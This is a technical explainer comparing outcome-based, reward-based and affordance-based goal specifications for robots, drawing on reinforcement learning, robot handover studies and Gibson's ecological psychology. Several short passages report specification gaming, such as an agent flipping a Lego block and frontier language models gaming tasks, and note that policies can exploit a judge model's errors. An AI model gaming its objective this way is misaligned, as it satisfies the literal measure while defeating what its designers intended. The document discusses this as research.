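# Specifying robot goals as affordances instead of states or outcomes

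## What affordances, rewards and misspecified goals are

An affordance is an action that an environment makes possible for an agent with a particular body and particular skills. A stair affords climbing to an agent with long enough legs, and a handle affords gripping to one with a hand of the right size. Engineers usually specify a robot's goal as a condition that the world should end up in, or they write a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and train the robot to get a high total. A goal can also be an affordance, in which case the robot's task is to create or preserve a relation between a body and the things around it.

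The job of picking up a mug of coffee and handing it to someone can be specified in three ways. As a final state, the goal is that the person has the mug in their hand with the coffee still in it, however it got there. A reward would give the robot one point when the person's hand holds the mug, and perhaps deduct a little for every second that passes and more for spilled coffee. As a relation between the hands and the mug, the goal is that the robot's fingers hold the mug by its body, the handle points towards the person, and nothing stops the person's hand from closing on it.

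All three describe the same handover when it goes well, but a robot can satisfy one without satisfying the others. It could reach the final state while gripping the handle, so that the person has to take a hot mug by its sides. It could also satisfy the relation with an empty mug.

### Goals as rewards

The usual mathematics for final states and rewards comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying what the agent should want and leaving open how it should behave. The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which has five parts, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

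- $\mathcal{S}$, the states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the mug is, how full it is, where the person stands and, if the designer includes it, how the robot's own arm is bent.
- $\mathcal{A}$, the actions, such as the commands that the robot can send to its motors.
- $P$, the transitions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Closing the fingers around a mug usually leads to a state in which the fingers hold it, though not always.
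- $R$, the reward. $R(s, a, s')$ is the number that the agent receives for that step.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present step and not on anything earlier. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment $t$ onwards,

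$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and training searches for the policy with the largest expected return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives a small example. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the end, an agent that finishes in 15 steps earns $0.99^{15}$, or 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps earns 0.84. Discounting alone therefore puts a price on dawdling with the coffee.

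Specifying a final state as the goal is a special case of this scheme. In what Murphy calls a goal-conditioned process, the reward is 1 if the current state equals the goal state and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this would require every spoon in the kitchen to be in a specified position. A looser version gives a higher reward the more closely the current state resembles the goal. The state can be a camera image and the goal a sentence, and a vision-language model (which takes both images and text) turns each into a list of numbers so that a program can compare them.

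These definitions allow the state to include the robot's body. A designer could reward the robot for having its fingers on the side of the mug and leaving the handle clear, which would turn the relation between hand and mug into an ordinary reward. One of the main disagreements about relational goals is whether this means they are not a distinct kind of goal.

### What Gibson meant by an affordance

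The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defines the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". Affordances can be harmful as well as beneficial. For example, the brink of a cliff affords falling off.

Gibson's example of grasping shows why the definition needs both a body and its surroundings. To be graspable, an object must have opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Measuring the cube alone can't establish whether it is graspable, because a large enough gripper could grasp the ten-inch cube. Measuring the hand alone isn't enough either, because adding a handle to the ten-inch cube lets the same hand grasp it. Gibson concludes that an affordance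 must be measured on a scale taken from the animal, rather than as physicists measure things. What the animal or robot contributes, here the span of the hand and the skill to close it, is its ability, or effectivity. Psychologists still dispute whether the affordance belongs to the object or to the relation between object and agent, but they agree that it makes no sense without reference to some agent.

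An object can also have many affordances. Gibson points out that a stone that can serve as a missile can equally be a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob. The mug, too, affords drinking, throwing and trapping a spider. A goal stated as an affordance therefore has to specify which affordance is meant and for whose body.

### When the written goal is wrong

A goal is misspecified when the goal as written, or as the robot learned it, does not match the behaviour the designer intended. This can lead to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, an agent rewarded for the height of a Lego block's underside flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the task specification,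 not the learning algorithm, and expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a strong learner finds loopholes that a weak one would miss.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that specification gaming still occurs in every frontier language model tested, in most of the paper's eight settings. The settings were office, coding and multiple-choice tasks, so the results show how common the failure is among capable systems but don't give a rate for robots.

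### Perceiving, filtering and aiming

Work on robots uses the word "affordance" for at least three different jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One use of the term "affordance" is to describe perception. Gibson held that people looking at an object normally notice what it lets them do, and pick out its colour or size only when they have a reason to. Roboticists have built on this idea, and in a review of the field, *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents*, Ardón, Pairet and colleagues (2021) found the same elements in many formal schemes: an object, an action on it and the effect of that action. For example, pushing a ball makes it roll, and a robot that has learned this relation for round objects in general can expect an apple to roll too. This knowledge lets the robot predict what a push would do, but gives it no reason to push anything.

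*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) proposes that living things predict which actions are open to them now and which will open up later, and that goal-directed behaviour consists in choosing actions that create or remove affordances. But creating an affordance can be just a means to another goal. For example, an animal may clear a path only because it wants the food at the other end.

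Affordances also filter the actions that a robot considers. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025), which describes a formal vocabulary for service robots, links each action to the affordances it requires. An action is feasible only if the surroundings allow it and the robot can carry it out, so whether a drawer is openable depends partly on the robot. The goal is specified separately. In *Ontology-Driven Robotic Specification Synthesis* (2026), every objective has a goal state, a task turns the initial state into that goal state, and affordances are the means of interaction that match what the robot can do. Current practice looks similar in the survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026), which describes autonomy as selecting and coordinating available capabilities toward a specified goal. A filter can rule out lifting a mug by its handle because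 the robot's fingers are too thick to fit through, but it doesn't determine whether anyone wants the mug.

Finally, an affordance can be the goal itself, in which case the robot's success depends on whether the relation holds. Affordance templates come close to this. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) builds on templates that engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center developed for the humanoid robot Valkyrie and the 2013 trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition. Each template defines a reusable behaviour relative to a feature of the surroundings, such as a door, valve or ladder. But if the engineers would have been just as satisfied with a valve closed some other way, the template was a method and the goal was a closed valve.

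The same question applies to the mug example. Suppose the robot slides the mug across the table and the person picks it up. If the goal was a final state, the robot has succeeded, even if it used affordances to see the mug or choose the push. The robot has failed if its goal was to hold out the mug with its handle free, and only in this case has an affordance replaced an outcome goal. Much of the evidence for affordances in robotics is therefore not relevant here, because affordances may help a robot see better or plan faster without changing its goals.

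### Using an affordance and keeping one available

Goals that consist of affordances come in two forms. A robot may have to use an affordance, for example by gripping a handle, climbing a stair or going through a doorway. Or it may have to keep an affordance available, for example by leaving a doorway passable, whether or not anyone ever performs the action.

This difference matters when handing things over. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on how people and robots pass objects, notes that the receiver can only grasp the part the giver has left free. A person holds a screwdriver by its handle to tighten a screw, but should hold it by the metal rod when passing it on, so that the receiver can take the handle. Similarly, a robot uses the handle when pouring from a jug but leaves a mug's handle free for the receiver when handing it over.

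Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContactHandover*, turned "leave the handle free" into a formula. Their system first predicts where a person would touch the object, having learned from records of where 50 people touched each of 27 household objects. It then gives every possible robot grasp $g$ a score,

$$C(g) = \lambda\, S(g) - (1 - \lambda)\, O(g),$$

where $S(g)$ is the system's confidence that the grasp will hold, $O(g)$ is the share of the person's predicted contact points that the gripper would block, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them (one half in their experiments). To find $O(g)$, the program draws a line outward from each contact point and checks whether it runs into the gripper. The robot executes the grasp with the highest score and then turns the object so that the contact points lie close to the person's eyes.

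In simulation, the full system succeeded in 68.5% of handovers. The rate fell to 63.0% without the penalty for blocked contact points and to 51.1% without the turning step, so orientation mattered more than the choice of grasp. A handover counted as a success if more than half of the contact points were visible to the simulated receiver and more than half were within reach, whether or not anyone took the object. The researchers therefore measured whether the affordance was available, not whether it was used. The robot pursued this affordance by picking the grasp with the highest score, which complicates the view that relational goals are an alternative to scores.

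A goal of keeping something available also has to specify whose body determines what counts as available, and often it is not the robot's. Wang and colleagues define "within reach" by the length of the receiver's arm. *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* (2020) goes further and chooses where to offer the object according to how well the receiver can move their arm, so the right place to hold out the same mug differs between people. Similarly, a cleaning robot that parks its bucket in a doorway may leave enough room for a walking adult but not for a wheelchair, so whether the doorway is "passable" depends on the resident.

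Designers can specify a relation as the goal and still choose the wrong one. In *LLM-Handover* (Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm passed objects to 14 people. A language model predicted which part of the object the person would want to hold, and the robot left that part free when it gripped the object. The robot then turned the object until the line from its own grip to the person's expected grip pointed at the person. This rule fixed the direction of the line but let the object rotate around it. The mug arrived with its handle towards the person, as specified, but with its opening towards the floor. People had to adjust their grip on the mug in 14% of handovers, against 7% with an older system, but with 14 participants that is two people against one, so the figures mean little. The goal was still clearly misspecified, because the robot achieved the relation its designers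 wrote down but nobody could drink from a mug in that position. Tulbure and colleagues list keeping a cup upright among the constraints they hope to add.

Four groups disagree about whether designers could specify robot goals as relations between bodies and their surroundings, instead of rewarding states of the world, and whether robots would then have fewer wrong goals. They are defenders of outcome goals, ecological psychologists in Gibson's tradition, engineers who specify robot tasks as grasps and spatial constraints, and those who think affordances can only limit action. They dispute whether a relational goal can express anything that a goal over states could not, once the state includes the body. They also dispute whether designers get relational goals wrong less often, which the example of the upturned mug does not settle. Finally, they disagree about whether such goals can capture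 what people want, since the person who asked for the mug presumably wanted the coffee.

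## The case for stating robot goals as outcomes

Defenders of outcome goals think a goal should describe what people want to be true of the world and leave the robot to work out the rest. Someone who asks a robot for coffee, for example, probably doesn't care which of its fingers touch the mug. Defenders have a mathematical argument that rewards can express any coherent goal, and several practical arguments for rewarding results rather than methods. The mathematics is solid, but it supports rewards in general, so the case for outcomes depends on the practical arguments.

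### The reward hypothesis

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) state the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, called the reward, that the agent receives at each time step. For example, a robot in a maze can lose a point for every time step before it escapes, and a robot that collects empty cans can earn a point per can.

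*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that researchers should relax. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals the hypothesis holds for. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observed and did, in order. Since actions have uncertain results, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. They prove that a Markov reward can express such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

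*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or considers them equally good. *Transitivity* requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out circular preferences.

*Independence* is more demanding. It requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit attached can break this axiom. Suppose a café wants the fastest deliveries possible, as long as the robot spills no more than 1% of them on average. A careful robot never spills and a fast one spills 1.5%, so the café must prefer the careful one. Now suppose a third robot that never spills makes half of all deliveries. If the fast robot makes the other half, the overall spill rate is 0.75%, which is within the limit, so the café should now prefer the fast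 robot, even though the same alternative was added to both options.

*Continuity* requires that if delivering the coffee is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than scalding someone, there is some risk of scalding at which trying is exactly as good as not trying. This break-even risk determines the size of the rewards. If a delivery is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0 and the break-even risk is one scald in 1,000 attempts, a scald must be worth −9,990. A designer who would not accept any risk of scalding for any amount of coffee violates the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such "lexicographic" goals, which rank one objective strictly above another.

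Bowling and colleagues add the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different histories, $A$ and $B$. Writing $u$ for how good a history is, the axiom requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Having to wait for the kettle may make the difference between a full mug and a half-full one matter less, but it can't make the half-full mug better. The first four axioms already guarantee some kind of reward, though it may depend on everything that happened earlier. With the fifth, the value of a history breaks down into

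$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. A robot that should set cups down on the left and right alternately breaks the fifth axiom, because the better side now depends on where the last cup went. Some tasks therefore have no Markov reward over the state as the designer first wrote it, though here recording the last side in the state removes the obstacle.

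The theorem also covers goals that belong to the robot's designer rather than to the robot. The preferences are then over what the designer observes. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building the reward from the preferences.

The theorem is a good reply to people who think a single number is too crude to capture a goal, but it doesn't favour outcomes over methods. A history includes every action, so preferences about how the robot grips the mug can become rewards, just as preferences about whether the coffee arrives can. Sutton and Barto themselves count a robot's motors and linkages as part of its environment. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe reward as one of several goal languages, whose numbers have meaning only through the preferences they encode.

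### Why reward the result and not the method

One reason to state a goal as an outcome is that the outcome stays the same when the robot changes. The coffee has arrived whether a two-fingered gripper, a suction cup or a person brought it, but a goal that refers to fingers has to be rewritten for a robot without them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Ng and Russell, who call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". However, they were comparing rewards with policies, which contain many details specific to one body. Their remark is weaker support for choosing outcomes over relations, since a reward can also be defined on a relation.

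Outcomes are also easier to check. Gureckis Lab's introduction to reinforcement learning gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. It is simple to count the objects the robot has put away, but only someone who had already solved the problem could tell it the correct action at every moment. The person checking doesn't need to have watched the robot or know how it did the task.

Finally, a goal that specifies only the result allows solutions the designer didn't think of. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might make them even when doing so loses the game. They also describe an experiment in which Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in turbulent air. The glider learned to spiral upwards inside columns of rising air, although nobody had programmed it to circle.

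The glider also complicates the case for pure outcome goals, though. Reddy and colleagues first rewarded the height gained by the end of each flight, with a large penalty for hitting the ground, and the glider failed to learn in flights of realistic length. It learned best when they rewarded it every second for the vertical speed and acceleration of the air around it. Height remained the measure of success, but the researchers had to train on a proxy because a reward based only on the outcome came too late for the glider to learn much from it.

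### Showing the robot a picture of the goal

A simple way to specify an outcome is to give the robot a photograph of the finished scene. He and Myers (2023), in *Goal representations for instruction following*, explain that this suits robot learning because any recording of a robot is a correct demonstration of how to reach the scene it ends in. Researchers can therefore label old recordings with their final scenes, which is called hindsight relabelling, and train on data that nobody has annotated. A program can also compare a goal image directly with what the camera sees.

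Goal images are awkward because the user usually has to do the task before photographing the result. GRIF, a system from Myers and He, lets the user type an instruction instead. It trains on 7,000 recordings with written instructions and 47,000 without, and learns similar representations for an instruction and the matching pair of before and after images. This lets it apply skills learned from images when following typed instructions. In tests on 15 real tasks, a policy trained only on the recordings with instructions completed none, mostly because it handled objects badly. GRIF handled objects well and generalised best of the methods tested.

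He and Myers say that GRIF is poorly suited to instructions about how to do something, such as "pour the water slowly". A photograph of a full glass looks the same no matter how fast the water was poured.

### Vision-language models as judges

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score the robot's attempts. Writing a scoring rule for each task is slow, so several groups now use a vision-language model (VLM) to score them instead.

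In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM. They collected videos of tasks from 24 sources, of which 20 were recordings of real robots, two were of people handling objects and two were of simulated robots. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled each frame with its position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This needs no human labelling, but it treats elapsed time as progress, so the labels keep rising even while a robot hesitates.

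Wu and colleagues used these frames to train three separate judges. The first estimates progress in tenths from a single frame, the second identifies which of two frames is closer to completion, and the third classifies the task as complete or incomplete. The progress judge came within two tenths of the label 51% of the time, compared with 42% for unmodified Qwen3-VL. The completion judge was right 69% of the time, no real improvement on the unmodified model.

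The researchers then used each judge's scores to further train a robot policy that had learned by imitation, with a new score every ten steps. On ManiSkill3, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress judge, 57.0% with the completion judge and 56.6% with the comparison judge. Training on the sum of all three scores gave 55.3%. A reward computed from the simulator's exact data reached only 60.7%, so the test left little room to distinguish good judges from bad ones. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, with a spread of one to three points between evaluation runs.

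The results on real robots were clearer. Wu and colleagues tested four tasks, split between two kinds of robot. For each task, they recorded 60 attempts, scored them with a progress judge and retrained the robot to imitate the high-scoring ones. They did this once with their own judge and once with unmodified Qwen3-VL. The table gives successes out of 60.

| Task | Before retraining | Unmodified Qwen3-VL as judge | Trained judge |
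|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The trained judge helped on every task. The unmodified model did slightly better with the tissue, but its scores made the robot much worse at opening a drawer. Both cases used the same intended outcomes and recorded attempts, so the difference came from the judge.

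Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, think that asking a VLM for a precise score is a mistake, because such models are better at answering questions about pictures. Their method, VLMeg, asks for at most one yes-or-no answer per attempt:

1. The researchers adapt a video generator to the task using three to five videos of successful attempts. At the start of each new attempt, the generator takes the first camera image and produces a video of the task going well from there.
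2. A small network compares every camera image from the attempt with the later frames of the generated video. If no image is similar enough, the attempt earns no success reward and the VLM never sees it.
3. Otherwise, the program picks the most similar image. This avoids relying on the last image, in which the arm may be blocking the view.
4. The VLM (GPT-5.5) receives the starting image, the final frame of the generated video and the chosen image. It answers 1 if the chosen image shows the completed task and 0 if not.
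5. The program multiplies the answer by ten and adds it to the reward for every step of the attempt, together with a separate reward for following the generated video.

Liu and colleagues tested VLMeg on 12 simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a door or fitting a ring onto a peg, with robots that learned from scratch. VLMeg outperformed five other VLM-based rewards on all 12, though several of the others also did fairly well on easy tasks such as closing a drawer. The paper shows success rates only as curves, so the size of the lead is hard to state. They also trained a real Franka arm to close a drawer, put an apple on a plate and stack cubes. With VLMeg, success rates rose steadily and people had to step in less and less during training. With RoboReward, a rival model that scores progress, people had to keep stepping in because the model did not reliably distinguish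 near-successes from real ones.

In another test, Liu and colleagues removed the VLM's answer and kept only the reward for following the generated video. This reward could be high even when the robot copied the expert's arm movements without completing the task. Checking the result revealed this failure, which is good evidence for stating goals as outcomes.

The VLM's judgments depended more on the robot's body than the argument for outcomes allows. On 20 images of a faucet task, half of them successes, the VLM was right 42% of the time without the reference images and 100% of the time with them. But in those images the arm was close to its position in the expert video. When the arm was somewhere else, the VLM recognised only 20% of the successes, even though nothing blocked its view. Most of VLMeg's prompts include an instruction to ignore the arm, but the faucet prompts don't, so adding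 it might help.

### When the judge is unsure

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so a robot can learn to fail if its judge mistakes failures for successes. To guard against this, *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds reward when the judge is uncertain. The judge is a network trained on ordinary footage of people, animals and vehicles to compare short video clips. For a new task, it needs one video of a successful attempt. It compares the robot's most recent frames with every clip in that video and estimates progress from the position of the best match.

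The estimate counts only if the match is good enough. The threshold for clip $j$ is

$$\delta_j = m_j - 0.5,$$

where $m_j$ is the highest score that the clip gets when the program compares the video with itself. The robot earns a point when a confident match puts it further along than it has been before, and otherwise earns nothing. Standing still in a promising position therefore doesn't pay.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without the threshold, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much, and four rival models gave it 82% to 97% of the successful attempt's reward. A single pair of attempts can't show how often this happens, but the training results are consistent with it. After 90 practice attempts on a real two-armed robot, the policy trained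 with RARM folded the shirt in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 7 for a policy rewarded only for final success and 9 for one trained with the progress model Robometer. When the task was to pass a container from one arm to the other, the three policies succeeded 23, 14 and 5 times respectively, so an unreliable progress model was worse than a plain success signal. In the simulated experiments, Yang and colleagues also gave the robot a true success signal, so RARM supplemented that signal rather than replacing it.

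### Repairing the reward and keeping the form

Defenders of outcome goals accept that designers often write the wrong reward, but they see this as a reason to write a better one. The designers of the agent that flipped the Lego block could have rewarded the outcome they wanted, which was for the block to rest on top of another one.

Sometimes the designers have listed the right outcomes but given one of them the wrong value, and they only need to change that number. Suppose the designers of the coffee robot had set the penalty for a scald at 50 instead of 9,990. A robot that scalded one person in ten would average $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ per attempt, which is more than the 0 it would get for doing nothing.

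The robot can also learn the reward from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what people are trying to achieve from how they behave. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. Inferring the reward is difficult because the same behaviour usually fits many reward functions. Someone who carries a mug by its body might be keeping the handle free for the next person, or might just have picked it up that way.

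Whether designers repair the reward or have the robot learn it, the defenders' answer assumes that some person or system can recognise the outcome. Yang and colleagues warn that colour images may not show how stable a grip is or how much force the robot is using. A mug that is about to slip can look much like one held firmly. The answer also assumes that the judge stays accurate while a policy is trained on its judgements, but policies can learn to exploit a VLM's mistakes.

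The judge must also recognise successes that look unfamiliar, or the robot loses the freedom to find its own solutions. Current judges do this poorly because much of their accuracy depends on examples of what success looks like. VLMeg gives no success reward to an attempt that never resembles its generated video, even if the robot has found a better way to do the task. RARM tolerates some deviation. When Yang and colleagues pushed the simulated arm 20 cm off course partway through a task, the success rate fell from 96% to 48%, which was still twice that of the best competing method. But they leave open how to handle tasks that have several very different solutions. If a judge can't reliably tell that a faucet is closed wherever the robot's arm is, as a person can, it is partly rewarding the method rather than the outcome.

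## The case from ecological psychology for relations between body and environment

The robot's body is a distraction when judging an outcome, and most of VLMeg's prompts tell the judge to ignore the arm. Ecological psychologists start with the body instead. They hold that animals see their surroundings in terms of what they can do there, and that animals steer by keeping a steady relation to the things around them. Experiments on climbing, walking and catching support both ideas well. But those experiments are about how animals perceive and control their movements, and a robot's designer also has to tell the robot what to do.

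### Why animals would see what they can do

Warren (2021), in *Information is where you find it*, explains why Gibson thought the usual textbook account of vision was circular. In that account, countless different scenes could produce the same flat image in the eye. A narrow doorway nearby, for example, can have the same outline as a wide one further off. The brain must therefore use prior knowledge to infer the most likely scene. Gibson's objection was that if seeing requires knowledge of the world, it is hard to explain how any animal got that knowledge in the first place.

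Gibson proposed instead that the light reaching an animal contains patterns that are specific to things in its surroundings. A pattern is specific to a property if, under the conditions in which the animal lives, it occurs only when the property is present. An animal that can detect the pattern doesn't have to infer anything, which is what ecological psychologists mean by "direct" perception. Mace, an ecological psychologist, lists the claims that go with this view, including that no images or representations stand between the animal and the world and that memory contributes nothing to perception.

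One of Warren's examples is an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, that navigates using weak electric pulses. A nearby object casts a kind of electrical shadow on the fish's skin. The shadow is wider when the object is larger or further away, so the fish can't judge distance from width alone. But the ratio of the shadow's steepest slope to its peak strength depends on distance and is the same for most sizes, shapes and materials. When researchers trained the fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, this ratio closely predicted their choices.

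It also predicted the fish's mistakes. A perfect metal sphere 3 cm away produces the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away, and the fish misjudged the sphere's distance by the expected 1.5 cm. This error does the fish no harm, because they rarely meet metal spheres. But it shows that a pattern is specific only within a particular habitat, so a robot relying on one could go wrong in an unfamiliar kitchen.

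Gibson went further and argued that if light is specific to the layout of surfaces, and some layouts are affordances when measured against a body, then an animal can see the affordance itself. In his example, a surface can be sat on if it is level, flat, rigid, wide enough and knee-high, whatever its colour. He guessed that noticing this combination as a unit is easier than noticing each of its parts. Knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult, so a bench that an adult can sit on may be something a child has to climb.

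### Warren's stairs and doorways

Warren tested this idea with stairs in 1984. According to Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018) in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, he showed steps of different heights to a short group and a tall group and asked whether they could climb them. For each group he then found the critical height, which is the height that people judged climbable half the time. The tall group's critical height was greater, but in both groups it was 0.88 times leg length. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height, according to *Climbability*, a teaching page on the study.

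He also had a model of the body that explains why the limit falls there:

$$R_c = L + L_{\text{upper}} - L_{\text{lower}},$$

where $R_c$ is the critical height, $L$ is the length of the whole leg and the other two terms are the lengths of the upper and lower leg. The geometry is easy to picture. A person standing on one straight leg has their hip at height $L$. If they fold the other thigh up as far as it could possibly go, the knee rises above the hip by the length of the upper leg, and the foot hangs below the knee by the length of the lower leg. The foot can't reach a higher step than that. With an upper leg of 35 cm and a lower leg of 45 cm, the limit is 80 + 35 − 45 = 70 cm, or 0.875 of the leg's length.

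In two further experiments, Warren looked at comfort. He measured how much energy people used to climb stairs of different heights, and separately asked people which stairs they would prefer by sight. The cheapest height was about a quarter of leg length, and people preferred stairs close to that height. For two people whose legs are 75 cm and 90 cm long, the ratios give these figures:

| Leg length | Highest step judged climbable | Preferred step |
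|---|---|---|
| 75 cm | 66 cm | about 19 cm |
| 90 cm | 79 cm | about 23 cm |

A step 70 cm high is therefore a barrier to the first person and climbable for the second. The ratio of step height to leg length predicts what both will do, which height in metres alone cannot. Leg length is still an imperfect measure of climbing ability. The formula assumes a hip that folds completely, so it would set the limit too high for someone with a stiff hip, however long their legs.

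Warren and Suzanne Whang found the same pattern with doorways in 1987. They asked large and small adults to walk through gaps of different widths and recorded the width at which they started turning their shoulders. Large people started turning at wider gaps, but for both groups that width was 1.3 times their shoulder width. When people stood still and judged whether they could walk straight through, the boundary was 1.16 times their shoulder width. Someone with shoulders 45 cm wide would expect to fit straight through a 55 cm gap but turn slightly on reaching it.

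These results show that people judge gaps accurately for their own bodies, but not how they do it. Warren argues that they use the height of their own eyes as a ruler. If $\alpha$ is the angle from the horizon down to the base of the gap, and $\beta$ is half the angle between its two sides, then

$$\frac{G}{E} = \frac{2\tan\beta}{\tan\alpha},$$

where $G$ is the width of the gap and $E$ is the height of the viewer's eyes. The viewer doesn't need to know the distance or the width in centimetres. Shoulders are about a quarter as wide as the eyes are high, so a boundary of 1.16 shoulder widths corresponds to a gap of 0.29 eye heights.

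To test this, Warren and Whang secretly raised the floor behind a screen through which people viewed the gap. This made $\alpha$ smaller, so the gap should have looked wider. People did accept narrower gaps, and by the predicted amount. The boundary stayed at 0.29 times their eye height above the false floor. This is strong evidence that people use this ratio, because the experimenters changed the proposed information without changing the gap or the person's body. It also shows that people can misjudge an affordance badly enough to walk into a door frame.

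Bumblebees similarly turn sideways to fly through gaps narrower than about two wingspans, and larger bees start turning at wider gaps. Since a flying bee's eyes are not at a fixed height above the ground, it must measure the gap some other way. Warren suggests that, as it sways from side to side in front of the gap, it combines the apparent motion of the edges with the tilt of its body. The bees also often bump into the edges of small gaps, which may be how they learn to relate this measurement to their wingspan. People also have to relearn their own size when they put on a backpack.

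### Braking, catching and steering

Perceiving an affordance doesn't alone explain how an animal moves. Ecological psychologists think animals often control a movement by keeping a visible quantity constant, without first working out where they should end up.

David Lee's 1976 analysis of braking is the best-known example. Suppose a driver is approaching an obstacle of width $S$ at distance $Z$ and speed $V$. For small angles, the obstacle takes up an angle $\theta = S/Z$ in the driver's view, and this angle grows at the rate $\dot\theta = SV/Z^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives

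$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{Z}{V},$$

which is the time until the collision if the speed stays the same. The width has cancelled out, and the driver doesn't need to know the distance or the speed either. The image of the obstacle and its rate of growth are enough.

The driver can also use $\tau$ to control the brakes. If the car is slowing down at a rate $D$, then $\tau$ changes at the rate

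$$\dot\tau = -1 + \frac{ZD}{V^2}.$$

Stopping exactly at the obstacle with steady braking requires $D = V^2/2Z$, and substituting this gives $\dot\tau = -\tfrac12$. So the driver should brake harder if $\tau$ is falling by more than half a second every second, and can ease off if it is falling more slowly.

The same rule would work for the coffee robot. If it is 2 m from a table and moving at 0.5 m/s, $\tau$ is 4 seconds. If it then brakes steadily at the right rate, after one second it is 1.53 m away and moving at 0.44 m/s, and $\tau$ is 3.5 seconds. The robot will stop at the table although nobody gave it the table's coordinates or a schedule of speeds. In practice, a designer would want it to stop slightly short of the table. As Lobo and colleagues note, later research has improved on Lee's original measure and found that people also use other visual information to judge the time to contact.

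Catching a fly ball in baseball looks harder, because the fielder has to start running before it is obvious where the ball will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out a simple rule. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball fly for a total time $T$ with horizontal speed $v$. A fielder who is already standing at the landing point sees the ball at an angle of elevation $\alpha$, where

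$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v}\,t.$$

The numerator is the ball's height at time $t$ and the denominator is its horizontal distance from the fielder. The factor $(T-t)$ cancels, so $\tan\alpha$ rises at a constant rate. If $\tan\alpha$ rises at an increasing rate, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should run backwards. If the rise slows down, the ball will land in front, and the fielder should run forwards. In both cases the fielder keeps adjusting until the rate is steady. A fielder who is already running at a steady speed and will reach the ball just as it lands also sees $\tan\alpha$ rise at a constant rate, with $v$ now standing for the speed at which the two approach each other.

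A fielder who follows Chapman's rule never has to predict where the ball will land. In 2009, Fink, Foo and Warren changed the vertical motion of virtual balls in mid-flight to test whether people make this prediction anyway. People ran as they would if they were following the rule rather than calculating the landing point.

The driver and the fielder each keep a relation between themselves and an object at a certain value, and this results in the stop or the catch. Neither rule contains a target state of the world, such as a particular position for the driver or a known spot on the grass for the fielder.

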